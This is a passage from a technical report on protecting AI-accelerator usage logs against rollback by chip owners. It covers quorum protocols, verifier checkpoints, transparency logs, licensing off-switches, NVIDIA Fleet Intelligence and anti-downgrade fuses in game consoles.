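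The group first has to establish its membership. SGX processors carry certified keys that let a program prove to a remote machine what code it is running, so the helpers can check each other before they agree on keys for their messages. This check shows that a machine is genuine, but not that it belongs to this group, so an accelerator also needs a fixed list of members. Otherwise, its owner could route its queries to a second set of genuine machines that had never received the latest checkpoint.

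When a program on machine A needs to save a new state, A's helper raises the program's counter in its own table, then raises a counter that covers the table, say from 811 to 812. It signs the new value and sends it to the other helpers. Each records 812 and returns an echo. Once A's helper has enough valid echoes, it sends each one back to its sender, which checks it and returns a final acknowledgement. A accepts the new state and writes it to disk only after enough acknowledgements arrive. The second round confirms that the helpers still hold the value they echoed in the first.

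After A restarts, its helper agrees on new session keys with the other helpers and asks them for A's counter. They return the value they hold for A, along with their values for the rest of the group. A compares the highest value returned for it with the counter in the state saved on its disk, and stops if the saved state is older. A's helper uses the other values to refill its table so that it can assist the others again.

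ROTE raises the counter before saving the state, which can cause the lockout that Parno and colleagues describe. An accelerator should save its log before sending out the checkpoint. The accelerator can accept a log that runs past the checkpoint it gets back, as it can with a protected checkpoint on the die.

### How many machines a group needs

Let f be the number of compromised machines that the group must tolerate, and u the number that may be unavailable. ROTE needs a group of

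n = f + 2u + 1

To see why, note that the accelerator can't wait for more than n − u answers, or u missing machines could block it forever. The quorum is therefore n − u, which equals f + u + 1. Any two quorums of this size share at least

2(f + u + 1) − (f + 2u + 1) = f + 1

machines. At most f of these are compromised, so at least one honest machine that stored the latest checkpoint will answer after the restart.

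For example, a group that tolerates one compromised and two unavailable machines needs six members and a quorum of four. An accelerator saves checkpoint 812 with machines 1 to 4 while 5 and 6 are offline. When it restarts, 1 and 2 are offline and 3 to 6 answer. Machines 5 and 6 have only checkpoint 811, and machine 3, which is compromised, returns 811 even though it has 812. Machine 4 returns 812, which the accelerator uses because it is the highest-numbered checkpoint with the accelerator's own valid signature. A compromised machine can't forge a later checkpoint because it can't produce that signature.

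| Compromised (f) | Unavailable (u) | Group size | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 16 |

On a local network, an update added only 1 to 2 milliseconds. In a simulation of groups with up to 20 machines, updates and reads took at most about 3 milliseconds. Groups of two to six machines in distant places needed between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds. Even 1.4 seconds is acceptable for a usage log, because an accelerator that paused that long every hour would lose 0.04 percent of its time.

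Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting all participating platforms to their initial state. They call this all-or-nothing rollback. The claim covers an attacker who controls the operating systems, the network and the timing of restarts, and who has broken into up to f of the processors.

The claim also covers safety but not liveness. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) agree in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that ROTE is safe but point out that it can stall, because its second round needs the same machines that answered the first, and they may not all still be available.

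### Nimble and the price of waiting

*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to cloud storage. It keeps a replicated log of updates, so a customer can detect a rollback in an existing storage service without the provider's cooperation. To save time, it can register many updates together, but this leaves a period in which somebody could roll back recent data unnoticed.

*Rollbaccine* (2025) reports that its system was 208 times as fast as Nimble at operations such as creating and deleting files when Nimble's batching was switched off. The main cause was that Nimble copied its log entries to the other machines one at a time and waited for each. This comparison comes from a rival and uses a demanding workload, whereas an accelerator with hourly checkpoints has time to wait for every copy.

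### Helpers that restart

The helpers also lose power sometimes, and the owner can give them old state when they restart. *RR* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023) proposes a model for this kind of failure, in which each helper runs its program correctly but may restart with a stale table. A restarted helper marks its answers as suspicious until it has confirmed with enough others that its table is current.

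Let N be the number of helpers, M the most that could be rolled back, F the most that could be unreachable, and s the number of suspicious answers. The quorum W for saving a checkpoint and the quorum R for reading one must satisfy

W > M

N ≥ W + F

R > N − W + min(s, M)

The first condition ensures that at least one copy survives the worst rollback. The second ensures that the accelerator can save a checkpoint while F helpers are missing, and the third ensures that every read includes at least one up-to-date helper. When few helpers have restarted recently, a small read quorum is enough.

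Dinis and colleagues give an example with ten helpers in four data centres. One provider runs two centres with two helpers each, and two other providers each run one centre with three helpers. Any one centre can fail, so F is 3. If the providers do not collude, at worst the first provider rolls back all four of its helpers, so M is 4. With W set to 7, the read quorum grows with the number of suspicious answers.

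| Suspicious answers | Answers needed to read a checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 8 |

If four helpers have just restarted and three more are in a data centre that is down, only seven can answer, so the accelerator has to wait.

Keshavarzi and colleagues found a flaw in the storage protocol that Dinis and colleagues built on this model. A helper can acknowledge a checkpoint and then lose it in a restart. Suppose an accelerator sends checkpoint 813 to helpers X, Y and Z and needs two acknowledgements. Z acknowledges it and then restarts. Z refills its table from X and Y, which have not yet received 813, so Z goes back to 812. Y then receives 813 and acknowledges it. The accelerator now has two acknowledgements, but only Y holds the checkpoint. If the accelerator then restarts and gets its answers from X and Z, it will accept 812 as current.

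Numbering each helper's restarts fixes this. Z sends Y its new restart number when requesting Y's table, and Y includes that number in its acknowledgement to the accelerator. The accelerator can then detect that Z's acknowledgement predates Z's restart and request a new one. An accelerator's owner controls the power and the network and could cause the faulty sequence on purpose, so any group protocol for usage logs needs this check.

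Keshavarzi and colleagues also proved how large a group must be. Let k be the number of faulty helpers, including those that fail permanently, r the number of these that roll back, and b the number of sound helpers that restart at least once. A reliable store for a single value is possible if and only if

n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1

If two helpers are faulty and both roll back, five helpers are enough when no sound helper ever restarts, but seven are needed when two or more do. Nearly every machine in a data centre will restart over five years, so a designer should plan for seven. ROTE's formula also gives seven for two compromised and two unavailable machines. The isolated program in each helper therefore doesn't reduce the number of helpers needed.

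The TEE-Rex algorithm requires no storage that survives a power cut, because a restarted helper rebuilds its table from the working memory of the others. It never returns a stale value, however many helpers restart. But it needs some helpers to stay running, or at least restarts spaced far enough apart for each helper to recover before the next one fails. The algorithm would suit accelerators well, because they have plenty of working memory but no rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. A table with 48 bytes for each of 1,000 accelerators takes only 48 kilobytes.

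### Chimera's comparison of recovery methods

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, compare ways for a restarted machine to rejoin a group that keeps a shared log. They ran 21 machines, each with 5 gigabytes of log, and shut down and restarted 10 of them.

| Method | How a restarted machine recovers | Time to rejoin |
|---|---|---|
| No rollback protection | Loads its own disk | 6.2 seconds |
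| Trusted counter for every change | Loads its own disk and checks a counter | 6.3 seconds |
| Chimera | Checks a counter for a few critical values and can refill the log from other machines | 6.4 seconds |
| Copying from working memory | Fetches the log from the others, then sits out two terms of leadership | 24.5 seconds, plus the wait |
| Joining as a new member | Fetches everything from the beginning | 117 seconds |

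They also describe a method that accepts stale machines and enlarges the quorums instead, as Dinis and colleagues do. Recovery takes as long as it would with no protection.

Chimera uses a counter to protect the few values that exist on only one machine, such as which leader that machine voted for. A restarted machine can recover the log from the others. If a machine finds that its counter is ahead of its saved values, it can't determine whether it crashed or somebody rolled it back, so it takes the counter's value as its current term and gives up its vote for that term. An accelerator can apply the same principle by counting any gap between the group's checkpoint and the log on disk against its owner.

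Recovery time hardly matters for an accelerator, which can wait two minutes after a power cut. Two limits that Liu and colleagues acknowledge matter more. Chimera works only if fewer than half of the machines fail at the same time, and it doesn't yet support changes in the group's membership. Its software counter also relies on a group of machines, so it doesn't solve the problem of the whole group losing power.

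### One owner and one main switch

These systems assume that only some of the machines fail or come under an attacker's control. But a company that runs a training cluster controls all of the machines and the power supply for the whole hall.

Suppose a hall has 1,000 accelerators that store each other's checkpoints. On Monday night the owner shuts the hall down, copies every disk and restarts it. The cluster does an undeclared training run from Tuesday to Friday. On Friday night the owner shuts the hall down again, puts Monday's copies back on the disks and restores power. Every accelerator requests its latest checkpoint from the others, but their working memory is blank, so they can only reply from the tables on Monday's disks. The replies are validly signed and agree with each other, but they are four days old.

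The two-run argument applies to the whole hall. If no machine in the hall has protected memory and no message arrives from outside, the hall behaves like one large chip whose owner can restore all of its saved state. The formulas lead to the same conclusion, because if one owner can roll back every helper, M equals N and a quorum would need more helpers than there are.

An algorithm such as TEE-Rex would reject Monday's tables, because a restarted helper ignores its disk and waits for helpers that never stopped. If the whole hall shuts down, no such helpers remain, so all 1,000 accelerators would wait forever. But this protection assumes that a helper can distinguish a restart from its very first start, when an empty table is normal. A chip without lasting memory can't do that. As with replay-protected flash, the accelerator can burn one fuse when it joins the group and from then on treat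 an empty table as a loss of state. If the owner then switches off the whole group, it stays locked until the verifier unlocks it, rather than returning to its initial state.

Such lockouts would not be rare, because power failures and planned maintenance shut down a whole hall at once. Independent restarts would almost never cause one: if each accelerator in a group of seven restarted once a year and took five minutes, the chance of finding three down at once would be about 3 in 100 trillion. A verifier would have to approve a restart after each hall-wide shutdown, although one approval could cover the whole hall.

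Spreading a group of machines over two of the owner's sites helps with accidents, because the sites seldom lose power at the same moment. But the owner can still switch both off deliberately. The lost computing time wouldn't deter them, since an hour's shutdown is only 0.6 percent of a week-long training run.

Rolling back every accelerator in a data hall is easier to notice than rolling back one. At 1,200 watts each, 10,000 of Nvidia's B200s use about 12 megawatts at full load. If all their logs show four idle days while the site drew 12 megawatts, the electricity records contradict them. Quorum groups should therefore be large. If each group covered only the seven accelerators in one server rack, an owner could reset one rack at a time, and the missing hours would be much harder to find in the site's total electricity use.

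A few well-protected machines could also serve as anchors for the hall. Each anchor would keep the latest checkpoint for every accelerator in memory that survives a power cut, such as the battery-backed memory of a hardware security module. It would replace a checkpoint only with a higher-numbered one signed by that accelerator. By ROTE's formula, five anchors with a quorum of four would tolerate two compromised anchors and one broken one. The hall would need five protected memories instead of 1,000, so their builder could spend far more on each. This is the most promising form of the method for a single owner with one large site. However, the anchors would be attractive targets, since breaking into three of them would expose every log in the hall to rollback.

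### Several owners or several states

A group of helper machines can do without protected memory if parties with different interests run them, because the owner of a cluster can shut down its own machines but not those of a competitor or a foreign government.

If each party runs three helpers, the design should withstand one party compromising or rolling back all three of its helpers while another party's three don't answer, either by accident or because that party refuses. Both f and u are then 3, and the group needs at least ten helpers.

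| Parties | Helpers | Enough for f = 3 and u = 3? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 12 | Yes |

Three parties are too few, no matter how many helpers each one runs. With m helpers each, they have 3m in total, but the group needs 3m + 1.

Under a treaty between two rival states, no quorum drawn only from those states can both prevent rollback and keep one state from disabling the other's accelerators. An accelerator that accepts answers from its own state's helpers alone lets that state roll back its log, but if it needs answers from the other state, the rival can disable it by staying silent. The two states would therefore need outsiders in the quorum, such as a neutral country and an international inspectorate.

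If four parties each run three helpers, a quorum of eight is enough to guard against any one party. Any two quorums share at least four helpers, which is more than one party runs, and nine helpers remain if one party refuses to answer. Two cooperating parties could still defeat this arrangement with their six helpers. A quorum of ten would stop them, but then any one party could block every restart.

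The parties' independence depends on who they are. Rival states have good reason to keep accurate records of each other's checkpoints. Competing cloud companies may have less reason to, because they are all subject to the same rules and might prefer weak logs. A regulator should therefore run some of the helpers itself. It could then detect a rollback by comparing the checkpoints it receives with the log, but the group can also stop the accelerator from resuming with an old log.

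Each helper would store only 4.8 megabytes for 100,000 accelerators. The helpers receive only the number and hash of each checkpoint, which don't reveal what an accelerator computed. The helpers' owners could still tell when a competitor's accelerators were running, unless each accelerator sends a checkpoint every hour, even when idle.

### Replacement chips

Helper machines fail, and each replacement joins the group with an empty table. Dinis and colleagues model replacing a helper as a rollback to its initial state. An owner who replaced enough helpers in quick succession could therefore erase a checkpoint without restoring any old disks.

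A new helper should copy the table from a quorum before responding to queries, and the group should finish admitting one helper before removing another. The verifier, not the owner, should sign the membership list. Otherwise, the owner could fill the group with machines that had never received the latest checkpoint.

The list of helpers must also survive a power cut, so it creates a smaller version of the original problem. An owner who restored last year's list could bring back retired helpers, along with their old tables. Liu and colleagues have a related problem, since their restarted machine needs the current member list before it can recover the log, but the latest list may exist only in that log. They therefore leave membership changes to future work.

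Fuses suit membership lists because membership changes far less often than a usage log. The verifier numbers the lists. Each accelerator burns one fuse when it accepts a new list, and it rejects any list with a lower number. If 5 percent of machines fail each year, a group of seven will need about two replacements in five years. A group of 1,000 will need about 250, which would use up nearly all of a 256-fuse counter if each replacement required a new list. If the verifier instead issued one list a month covering all the changes since the last, each accelerator would burn only 60 fuses in those five years.

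### Isolated sites

Some clusters have no outside network connection, for example because they do military or other secret work. A group within such a cluster can't include members outside the owner's control, so it needs either anchors with protected memory or an inspector who brings the verifier's permission after each complete shutdown.

A one-way link, which lets data out of a site but not in, is a partial solution. Helpers outside the site would receive every checkpoint and could expose a rollback later. But they couldn't send the latest checkpoint back to a restarting accelerator, so it would resume from whatever log its owner gave it.

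An owner with a working network could also pretend to be isolated, so each accelerator needs a deadline, as with replay-protected flash, after which it stops work until a quorum has confirmed its latest checkpoint. A 24-hour limit would let honest operators keep working through most network failures. It would also let a dishonest operator hide up to a day of work before each restart, unless the accelerator adds that time in advance to a total that the group already holds.

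## Detecting rollback by checkpoints sent to a verifier

A quorum identifies the latest checkpoint for a restarting accelerator, but the verifier needs this information most, and it can keep the latest checkpoint itself. If the owner restores an older log, the accelerator may accept it, but the verifier still has the later checkpoint on a computer the owner doesn't control.

A usage log does not affect the accelerator's calculations and matters only when somebody reads it, so it is enough for the reader to detect a rollback. Most rollback research protects software that acts on its own saved state, such as a program that limits password guesses, and that software must recognise an old copy before it does anything else. If the verifier detects the rollback, the chip needs a protected signing key, a source of random numbers and a route to the verifier, but no counter, battery or rewritable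 memory. The chip sends checkpoints, each of which is a single hash that covers all the data. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz et al., 2017) describes keeping such a hash as the classic solution for a single user of untrusted storage.

### The exchange, step by step

Suppose the verifier holds checkpoint 812, with hash h₈₁₂, and the next hourly report is due.

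1. The verifier publishes a new random number, the same one for every accelerator.
2. The accelerator writes entry e₈₁₃ to disk and computes h₈₁₃ = H(h₈₁₂ ‖ e₈₁₃). It signs a report that contains its identity, the position 813, the entry, the hash and the random number.
3. The verifier checks the signature and computes H(h₈₁₂ ‖ e₈₁₃) from its own copy of h₈₁₂. If the result equals h₈₁₃, the new log extends the old one.
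4. The verifier stores checkpoint 813 and returns a signed receipt.

The entry can be a hash of a more detailed record, which the owner keeps until an audit. The accelerator should mix a secret random value into that hash, because otherwise anyone could guess a record that contains only a few figures.

The published random number shows that the accelerator wrote the checkpoint in the hour it was due. Without it, an owner could let the chip idle on Monday and withhold that day's 24 checkpoints. On Tuesday the owner could deliver them one by one while the chip trained a model, then roll back Tuesday's real entries that night. The verifier would think the chip had been offline on Monday and idle on Tuesday.

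At each boot, the accelerator sends the verifier a new nonce. The verifier signs the nonce together with its latest checkpoint and returns both. The accelerator resumes only if its log contains that checkpoint.

As with a quorum, the accelerator must save each entry before reporting it, or an innocent power cut could look like a rollback.

### What an owner can still erase

The verifier can detect a rollback even without the exchange at boot if the restored log ends before the last checkpoint the verifier received.

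| What the owner does | What the verifier receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restores checkpoint 700 and lets the accelerator report | Position 701, although it already holds 812 | Exposed at the next report |
| Restores checkpoint 700 and withholds reports until the new log passes 812 | A log that does not extend h₈₁₂ | Exposed, with the signed checkpoints as proof |
| Restores checkpoint 812 after 50 more minutes of work | A valid extension of 812 | The entries for those 50 minutes disappear |
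| Stops all reports | Nothing | Visible as silence, but not as a rollback |

With the exchange at boot, the accelerator itself catches the first two rollbacks before it starts work.

The third row is the loss window. If a restart takes five minutes, an owner could hide 55 minutes of work in every hour by cutting the power just before each report. But a week-long training run would then need 168 restarts per accelerator, and each restart sends the verifier a request that the owner can't erase. The verifier can add an hour of unexplained use for each restart, which has the same effect as counting the hour in advance. An honest owner can avoid this addition by saving a final checkpoint and shutting down cleanly.

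The verifier also has its own clock. If an hour passes between two reports and the log records only five minutes of running time, the other 55 minutes are unexplained. Erased work therefore looks like time when the chip was off, unless the owner can speed up the chip's clock.

The loss window starts at the last checkpoint that the verifier received, not the last one that the accelerator made. If an accelerator is allowed to work for 24 hours without a receipt, its owner can erase up to 24 hours of logs, even if the accelerator makes a checkpoint every minute.

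### The traffic from 100,000 accelerators

A report needs about 176 bytes: 8 for the accelerator's identity, 8 for the position, 32 each for the entry, the hash and the random number, and 64 for a signature. The table gives the total for 100,000 accelerators.

| Interval | Reports per second | Data per day | Data over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 28 | 422 megabytes | 771 gigabytes |
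| Ten minutes | 167 | 2.5 gigabytes | 4.6 terabytes |
| One minute | 1,667 | 25 gigabytes | 46 terabytes |

With hourly reports, the whole fleet sends an average of only 39 kilobits a second. Opening a separate encrypted connection for each report would add several kilobytes to each one, but a site can send all its reports over one connection. One processor core can check thousands of signatures a second, so even reports sent every minute are a modest load.

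To detect rollbacks, the verifier needs to store only the latest signed report from each accelerator, about 18 megabytes in total. It should also keep older reports so it can recognise genuine log entries that an owner loses and later recovers.

### Several verifiers and a split history

An accelerator may have more than one verifier, such as a national regulator, a treaty body and a private auditor. The owner could then show them different versions of the log, switching between versions by restarting the accelerator.

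Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), the protocol that Brandenburger and colleagues designed for cloud services, makes such a split detectable. ROTE stores the latest state on other protected machines, whereas LCM stores it with the service's clients. Each client remembers the number and hash of its own last request and sends both with its next one. The service runs in a TEE and keeps a table of the last request from each client. It stops if a client's values don't match the table. Otherwise it carries out request o from client i, raises the request number t by one, and extends the chain:

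h = H(h ‖ o ‖ t ‖ i)

For a usage log, the verifiers would be the clients, and each of their queries would become a log entry. Suppose clients A, B and C last queried an accelerator at entries 818, 820 and 811, and the owner then restores the log as it stood at entry 812. When A sends its next query with the number 818 and the matching hash, the accelerator finds an earlier number for A in its table and stops. It does the same for B. But C's last query came before entry 812, so its values still match and C doesn't detect the rollback.

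The owner could therefore keep C on the restored log and keep A and B on the original. The two versions have different hashes from entry 813 on, so the owner can never merge them. If a later query from A reaches C's version, the accelerator stops. Researchers call this guarantee fork-linearizability. The three verifiers can expose the split by comparing their latest numbers and hashes over any channel that the owner doesn't control.

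C also gets a warning from the accelerator. Each LCM reply includes the number of the latest request that a majority of clients have confirmed, and this number stops rising on C's version because only C is active there. C can't tell from this alone whether the owner has cut off A and B or whether they have stopped querying, so the verifiers should query on a fixed schedule.

Brandenburger and colleagues tested LCM on a small database that ran under SGX on a desktop computer, with up to 32 clients. When processing requests in batches without waiting for the disk, LCM reached 0.72 to 0.98 times the throughput of the same SGX database without rollback protection. Surviving a crash requires waiting for the disk, and LCM with batching then reached 0.71 to 0.75 times the throughput of the unprotected version. A simulated hardware counter that took 60 milliseconds per update limited the database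 to about 12 operations a second.

A few queries an hour would not strain an accelerator, so the more useful result is that LCM adds only 45 or 46 bytes to each message. A bigger concern is that LCM assumes all clients are honest and trust each other, and has them share a single communication key. A dishonest verifier could use that key to send queries in another verifier's name. Rival states would need separate keys, and each accelerator would have to sign its checkpoints so that nobody else could forge them.

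### Consistency proofs and witnesses

The verifier's own records also need protection. A bribed official could replace checkpoint 812 with checkpoint 700, or one party to a treaty could delete checkpoints that clear the other of wrongdoing. Public transparency logs are already used where nobody fully trusts the record keeper. The best known is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Brandenburger and colleagues compare its use of hashes to that of fork-detecting protocols such as theirs.

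A transparency log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one root hash covers everything. For four entries a, b, c and d, the root is

R₄ = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

After the log adds e and f, the new root is

R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ H(e ‖ f))

A verifier that remembers R₄ needs only H(e ‖ f) to confirm that the larger log still contains the first four entries unchanged. A consistency proof consists of one or more such values, and their number grows with the logarithm of the log's length.

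A single accelerator doesn't need the tree. After a month without reports, the plain hash chain needs 720 hourly entries of 32 bytes, or 23 kilobytes, to connect the old checkpoint to the new one. The tree is more useful for the verifier's whole collection of checkpoints. Hourly reports from 100,000 accelerators add up to 4.38 billion in five years, but a consistency proof for all of them needs at most 34 hashes, or about 1.1 kilobytes. A similar proof lets an accelerator's owner confirm that a particular checkpoint is in the collection.

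The verifier could still show different trees to different people. Transparency logs counter this with witnesses, independent parties that each store the latest root they have seen. A witness signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof from the previous one, and readers accept only roots with enough signatures. As with a quorum of anchors, if four of five witnesses must sign, two dishonest witnesses cannot get two conflicting versions accepted. The witnesses receive only hashes, so they don't learn which accelerators were running.

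Witnesses protect the history only after an accelerator reports it. They can't recover a report that never reached the verifier, so they don't shorten the loss window.

### Accelerators that keep no state

A chip can go further and keep nothing that an owner could usefully restore. Petrie proposes this as a fallback for chips without secure memory, which would send the regulator a fresh request at each boot. If the chip is approved, the regulator signs the request immediately, and the chip can then run a set number of operations before it has to send another.

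The regulator's list of permissions becomes a simple usage record, because a chip that has received 30 allowances of 24 hours cannot have run for more than 720 hours. The list doesn't show what the chip did in those hours. But if the chip attaches its latest checkpoint to each request, the verifier gets both a firm limit on total hours and a log it can check for rollback.

A single permission check is weak mainly because an attacker may be able to disable it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls something essential, such as a switch that routes data, and has its own allowance of operations, which starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a 128-bit nonce, and an outside authority signs a licence for that nonce. After checking the signature, the block increases its allowance.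 It subtracts one for each operation and stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero.

Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. The blocks contain only the authority's public key, so attackers have no secret to extract. To use the chip without permission, they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

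Licensing puts a heavier load on the authority. If every block needs a separate licence each day, the authority must sign a billion licences a day for 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, or about 11,600 a second. The signatures alone would come to 64 gigabytes a day, 150 times the data in the hourly reports. This effort makes sense for a government that wants to stop unauthorised use, which is Petrie's aim, but it is excessive for a usage log.

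Both designs also depend on good random numbers. If an owner can make a block repeat a nonce, the block will accept an old licence again. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness and adding some blocks that use antifuses to number their licences instead of relying on nonces. These blocks would need non-volatile memory, about 2,000 antifuse bits each for daily licences over five years.

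An authority that issues the licences chips need to keep running can stop every chip by withholding them. A thief with its signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and if the authority lost the keys, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the keys. A verifier that only receives checkpoints has much less power, and its failure would delay detection without stopping anyone's work.

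### Silence and isolated sites

When an accelerator stops sending checkpoints, the verifier can't immediately tell whether the network has failed or the owner is hiding something, but it can usually find out from the log once the connection returns. If a site is offline for 48 hours, an honest owner whose accelerators kept working can produce 48 hourly entries that extend the last checkpoint, but an owner who erased a training run can only produce a log that shows the chips off for most of that time.

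A chip that really was off leaves the same gap in its checkpoints, and the site's electricity records can't show that one accelerator in a busy hall was off. The verifier should therefore count these hours as use, like any other gap, without trying to prove why the checkpoints stopped. An owner then couldn't lower the total hours of use by disconnecting the network on purpose.

Restarts are harder to handle when the verifier is down. An accelerator without lasting memory can't resume until the verifier answers, and even a verifier that works 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Issuing a restart permission in advance wouldn't solve this, because an accelerator that can't record that it has used the permission would accept it again at every boot. The emergency fuses suggested for a failed security chip would also cover this case.

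For running accelerators, Petrie would make each licence last several days, so the operator has time to repair the connection or use another route, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried to the site. Longer licences suit the off-switch, but for a log they extend the loss window. If a courier collects checkpoints from an isolated site once a week, the window is 168 hours. Every unplanned restart would also have to wait for the courier, so isolated sites need their own counter or other protected memory. If that memory fails, a remote verifier can still use the weekly checkpoints to catch older rollbacks.

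### Backups restored in good faith

Treating every restored backup as an attack would punish honest owners, but accepting the excuse without a record would make rollback easy.

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner et al., 2025) describes Rebound, a system that separates permitted rollbacks from attacks. An isolated program, the reference monitor, handles every change to the protected data. To restore an older version, an administrator must declare the rollback, and the monitor checks it against a policy. The monitor then records who requested the rollback and why in a tamper-evident log. This record becomes part of the new current state, so nobody can later remove it unnoticed.

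The monitor also has to protect the list of versions that administrators may restore. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could supply an old list with its genuine signature and lead an administrator to choose a version that the policy no longer allows. Rebound therefore includes the history and policy decisions in the latest signed state. In tests on software release pipelines, it added less than a second to simple builds and under 5 percent to complex ones.

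Rebound still needs a trusted monotonic counter to identify the latest state. For an accelerator, the verifier's memory can take the counter's place, and a usage log never has to go backwards at all. Suppose a disk fails when the verifier holds checkpoint 812, and the latest backup ends at 790. The accelerator reports the loss at boot and receives h₈₁₂. It then writes entry 813, "entries 791 to 812 missing after a disk failure", and computes

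h₈₁₃ = H(h₈₁₂ ‖ e₈₁₃)

The chain continues from its true position, because extending it requires only the last hash. The owner gets a working machine, and the gap stays on record. If the owner later finds the missing records on another disk, the verifier can check them against the entries it received.

The verifier can also learn from the number of restores. If 100,000 accelerators sit in servers of eight, each server has one log disk, and 1% of those disks fail each year, the verifier should expect about 125 declared losses annually. An owner who reports many more, or whose losses cluster around a particular week, would warrant an inspection.

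Burke and colleagues insist that auditors should not rely on an application's own account of what it did. For an accelerator, the protected logging circuit should therefore write the entry about the loss. The owner's software can supply the reason for it, but shouldn't be able to choose which entries are listed as missing.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Data-centre chips can already report to an outside party through Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, which NVIDIA says covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the service. The purpose is to let customers show the identity and location of their chips in US Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that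 the requirement applies to some overseas providers. NVIDIA had already made joining the service a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

The service relies on an agent, a program that the customer installs on each server. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the service, the agent reads data such as power, temperature and utilisation and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. Once a day or on request, the GPU also signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA compares them with the expected values. This check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100.

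The signed measurements show that a GPU is genuine and unmodified, but not how much it has been used. Utilisation figures reach NVIDIA through software on the customer's own server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes their path from the driver through the agent to the export, but does not mention a signature, hash chain or counter. The agent exports health data from a local database on the server, according to a package description from NVIDIA (2026). NVIDIA's *Usage* lists the commands an administrator can use to stop the agent or end its enrolment. The administrator also sets the label for the zone where a server is located.

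NVIDIA has published little about how the requirement will work. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has given neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying location in audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed enforcement procedures or penalties. It is therefore unclear what happens when a customer's agent stops reporting, which is the most important rule for a system that depends on regular reports.

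Fleet Intelligence could still carry checkpoints with little extra traffic. If a GPU kept a protected log and included its latest position and hash in the signed measurements, this would add 40 bytes to each daily check. The check would then expose any rollback past the previous day's checkpoint. NVIDIA would have to build the log into the GPU's protected firmware, since an agent on the customer's server could not guarantee the log's integrity. A regulator should also receive the checkpoints directly, because NVIDIA sells chips to the companies whose use the log would record.

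## How anti-downgrade fuses have held up in consoles and phones

Several of these designs depend on a counter that an accelerator's owner can't decrease, even with physical access to the hardware. Game consoles and phones are the largest public test of that assumption. Their makers have burned fuses in many millions of devices to stop people from reinstalling old firmware, and some owners have worked hard to bypass the fuses.

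In the cases below, there is no good evidence that anyone restored a burned fuse. Owners who defeated the protection attacked either the code that checks the fuses or the number the code compares with them. This supports using fuses to store a count, but a usage log would depend on the same kinds of code and keys that failed.

### Two counters in the Xbox 360

Microsoft's Xbox 360 has 768 fuses in its main processor. Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a guide by hobbyists who run their own software on the console, shows them in 12 rows of 64. Four rows hold the CPU key, a secret unique to each console. Another five rows count updates to the dashboard, the console's system software. Each update uses four fuses, so the 320 fuses in these rows have room for about 80 updates.

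Each installed dashboard has its own copy of the fuse count. The console compares that copy with the fuses at boot and won't start if they differ. An old dashboard normally has a lower count, so an updated console won't run it.

Microsoft had a pressing reason to block old versions. A version released on 31 October 2006 had a flaw that let unsigned programs take full control of the console, according to a timeline forahobby posted in *Xbox360 Hypervisor Vulnerability* (2007). Microsoft patched the flaw on 9 January 2007, but an owner who could reinstall the old version would get it back. According to Free60, Microsoft originally meant to burn fuses only for critical fixes, then decided to burn them at every dashboard update. Even at five updates a year, 80 steps would last 16 years.

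The fuses did not block the old version for long. Engadget's *eFuse blown, 360 homebrew now possible* (August 2007) reported that a group had returned a console to a vulnerable version with a timing attack, which works out a secret from how long a device takes to respond. The weakness was a setting meant for the factory that let the console start without the usual fuse check. Engadget describes the group as having changed a fuse, but burning another fuse could only have raised the count.

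An owner who knows the console's CPU key can defeat the dashboard counter more directly. Only that key protects the dashboard's copy of the count, so the owner can change the count in an old dashboard to match the fuses. The fuses still hold the right value, but comparing the two no longer detects the downgrade.

The Xbox has another fuse counter for its bootloader, the program that loads the rest of the system. Microsoft signs the bootloader and its number with a private key that no console contains. According to Free60, an owner who has accepted a certain bootloader update can't go back, even with the CPU key. Both counters use the same kind of fuse on the same chip, but the bootloader's was harder to defeat because the owner couldn't sign a different number. In 2011, hobbyists got around it by electrically disturbing the processor while it checked its boot code, which allowed modified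 software to run regardless of the fuses' values.

A usage log is closer to the weaker of these counters. Microsoft writes the firmware, so it can sign each version's number before the software reaches a console. A log's checkpoints come from the accelerator itself, so the key that signs them has to be on the chip. Anyone who extracts that key can sign a false checkpoint containing whatever number the fuses require, so the fuse counter protects the log only while the key stays secret.

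### The Nintendo Switch

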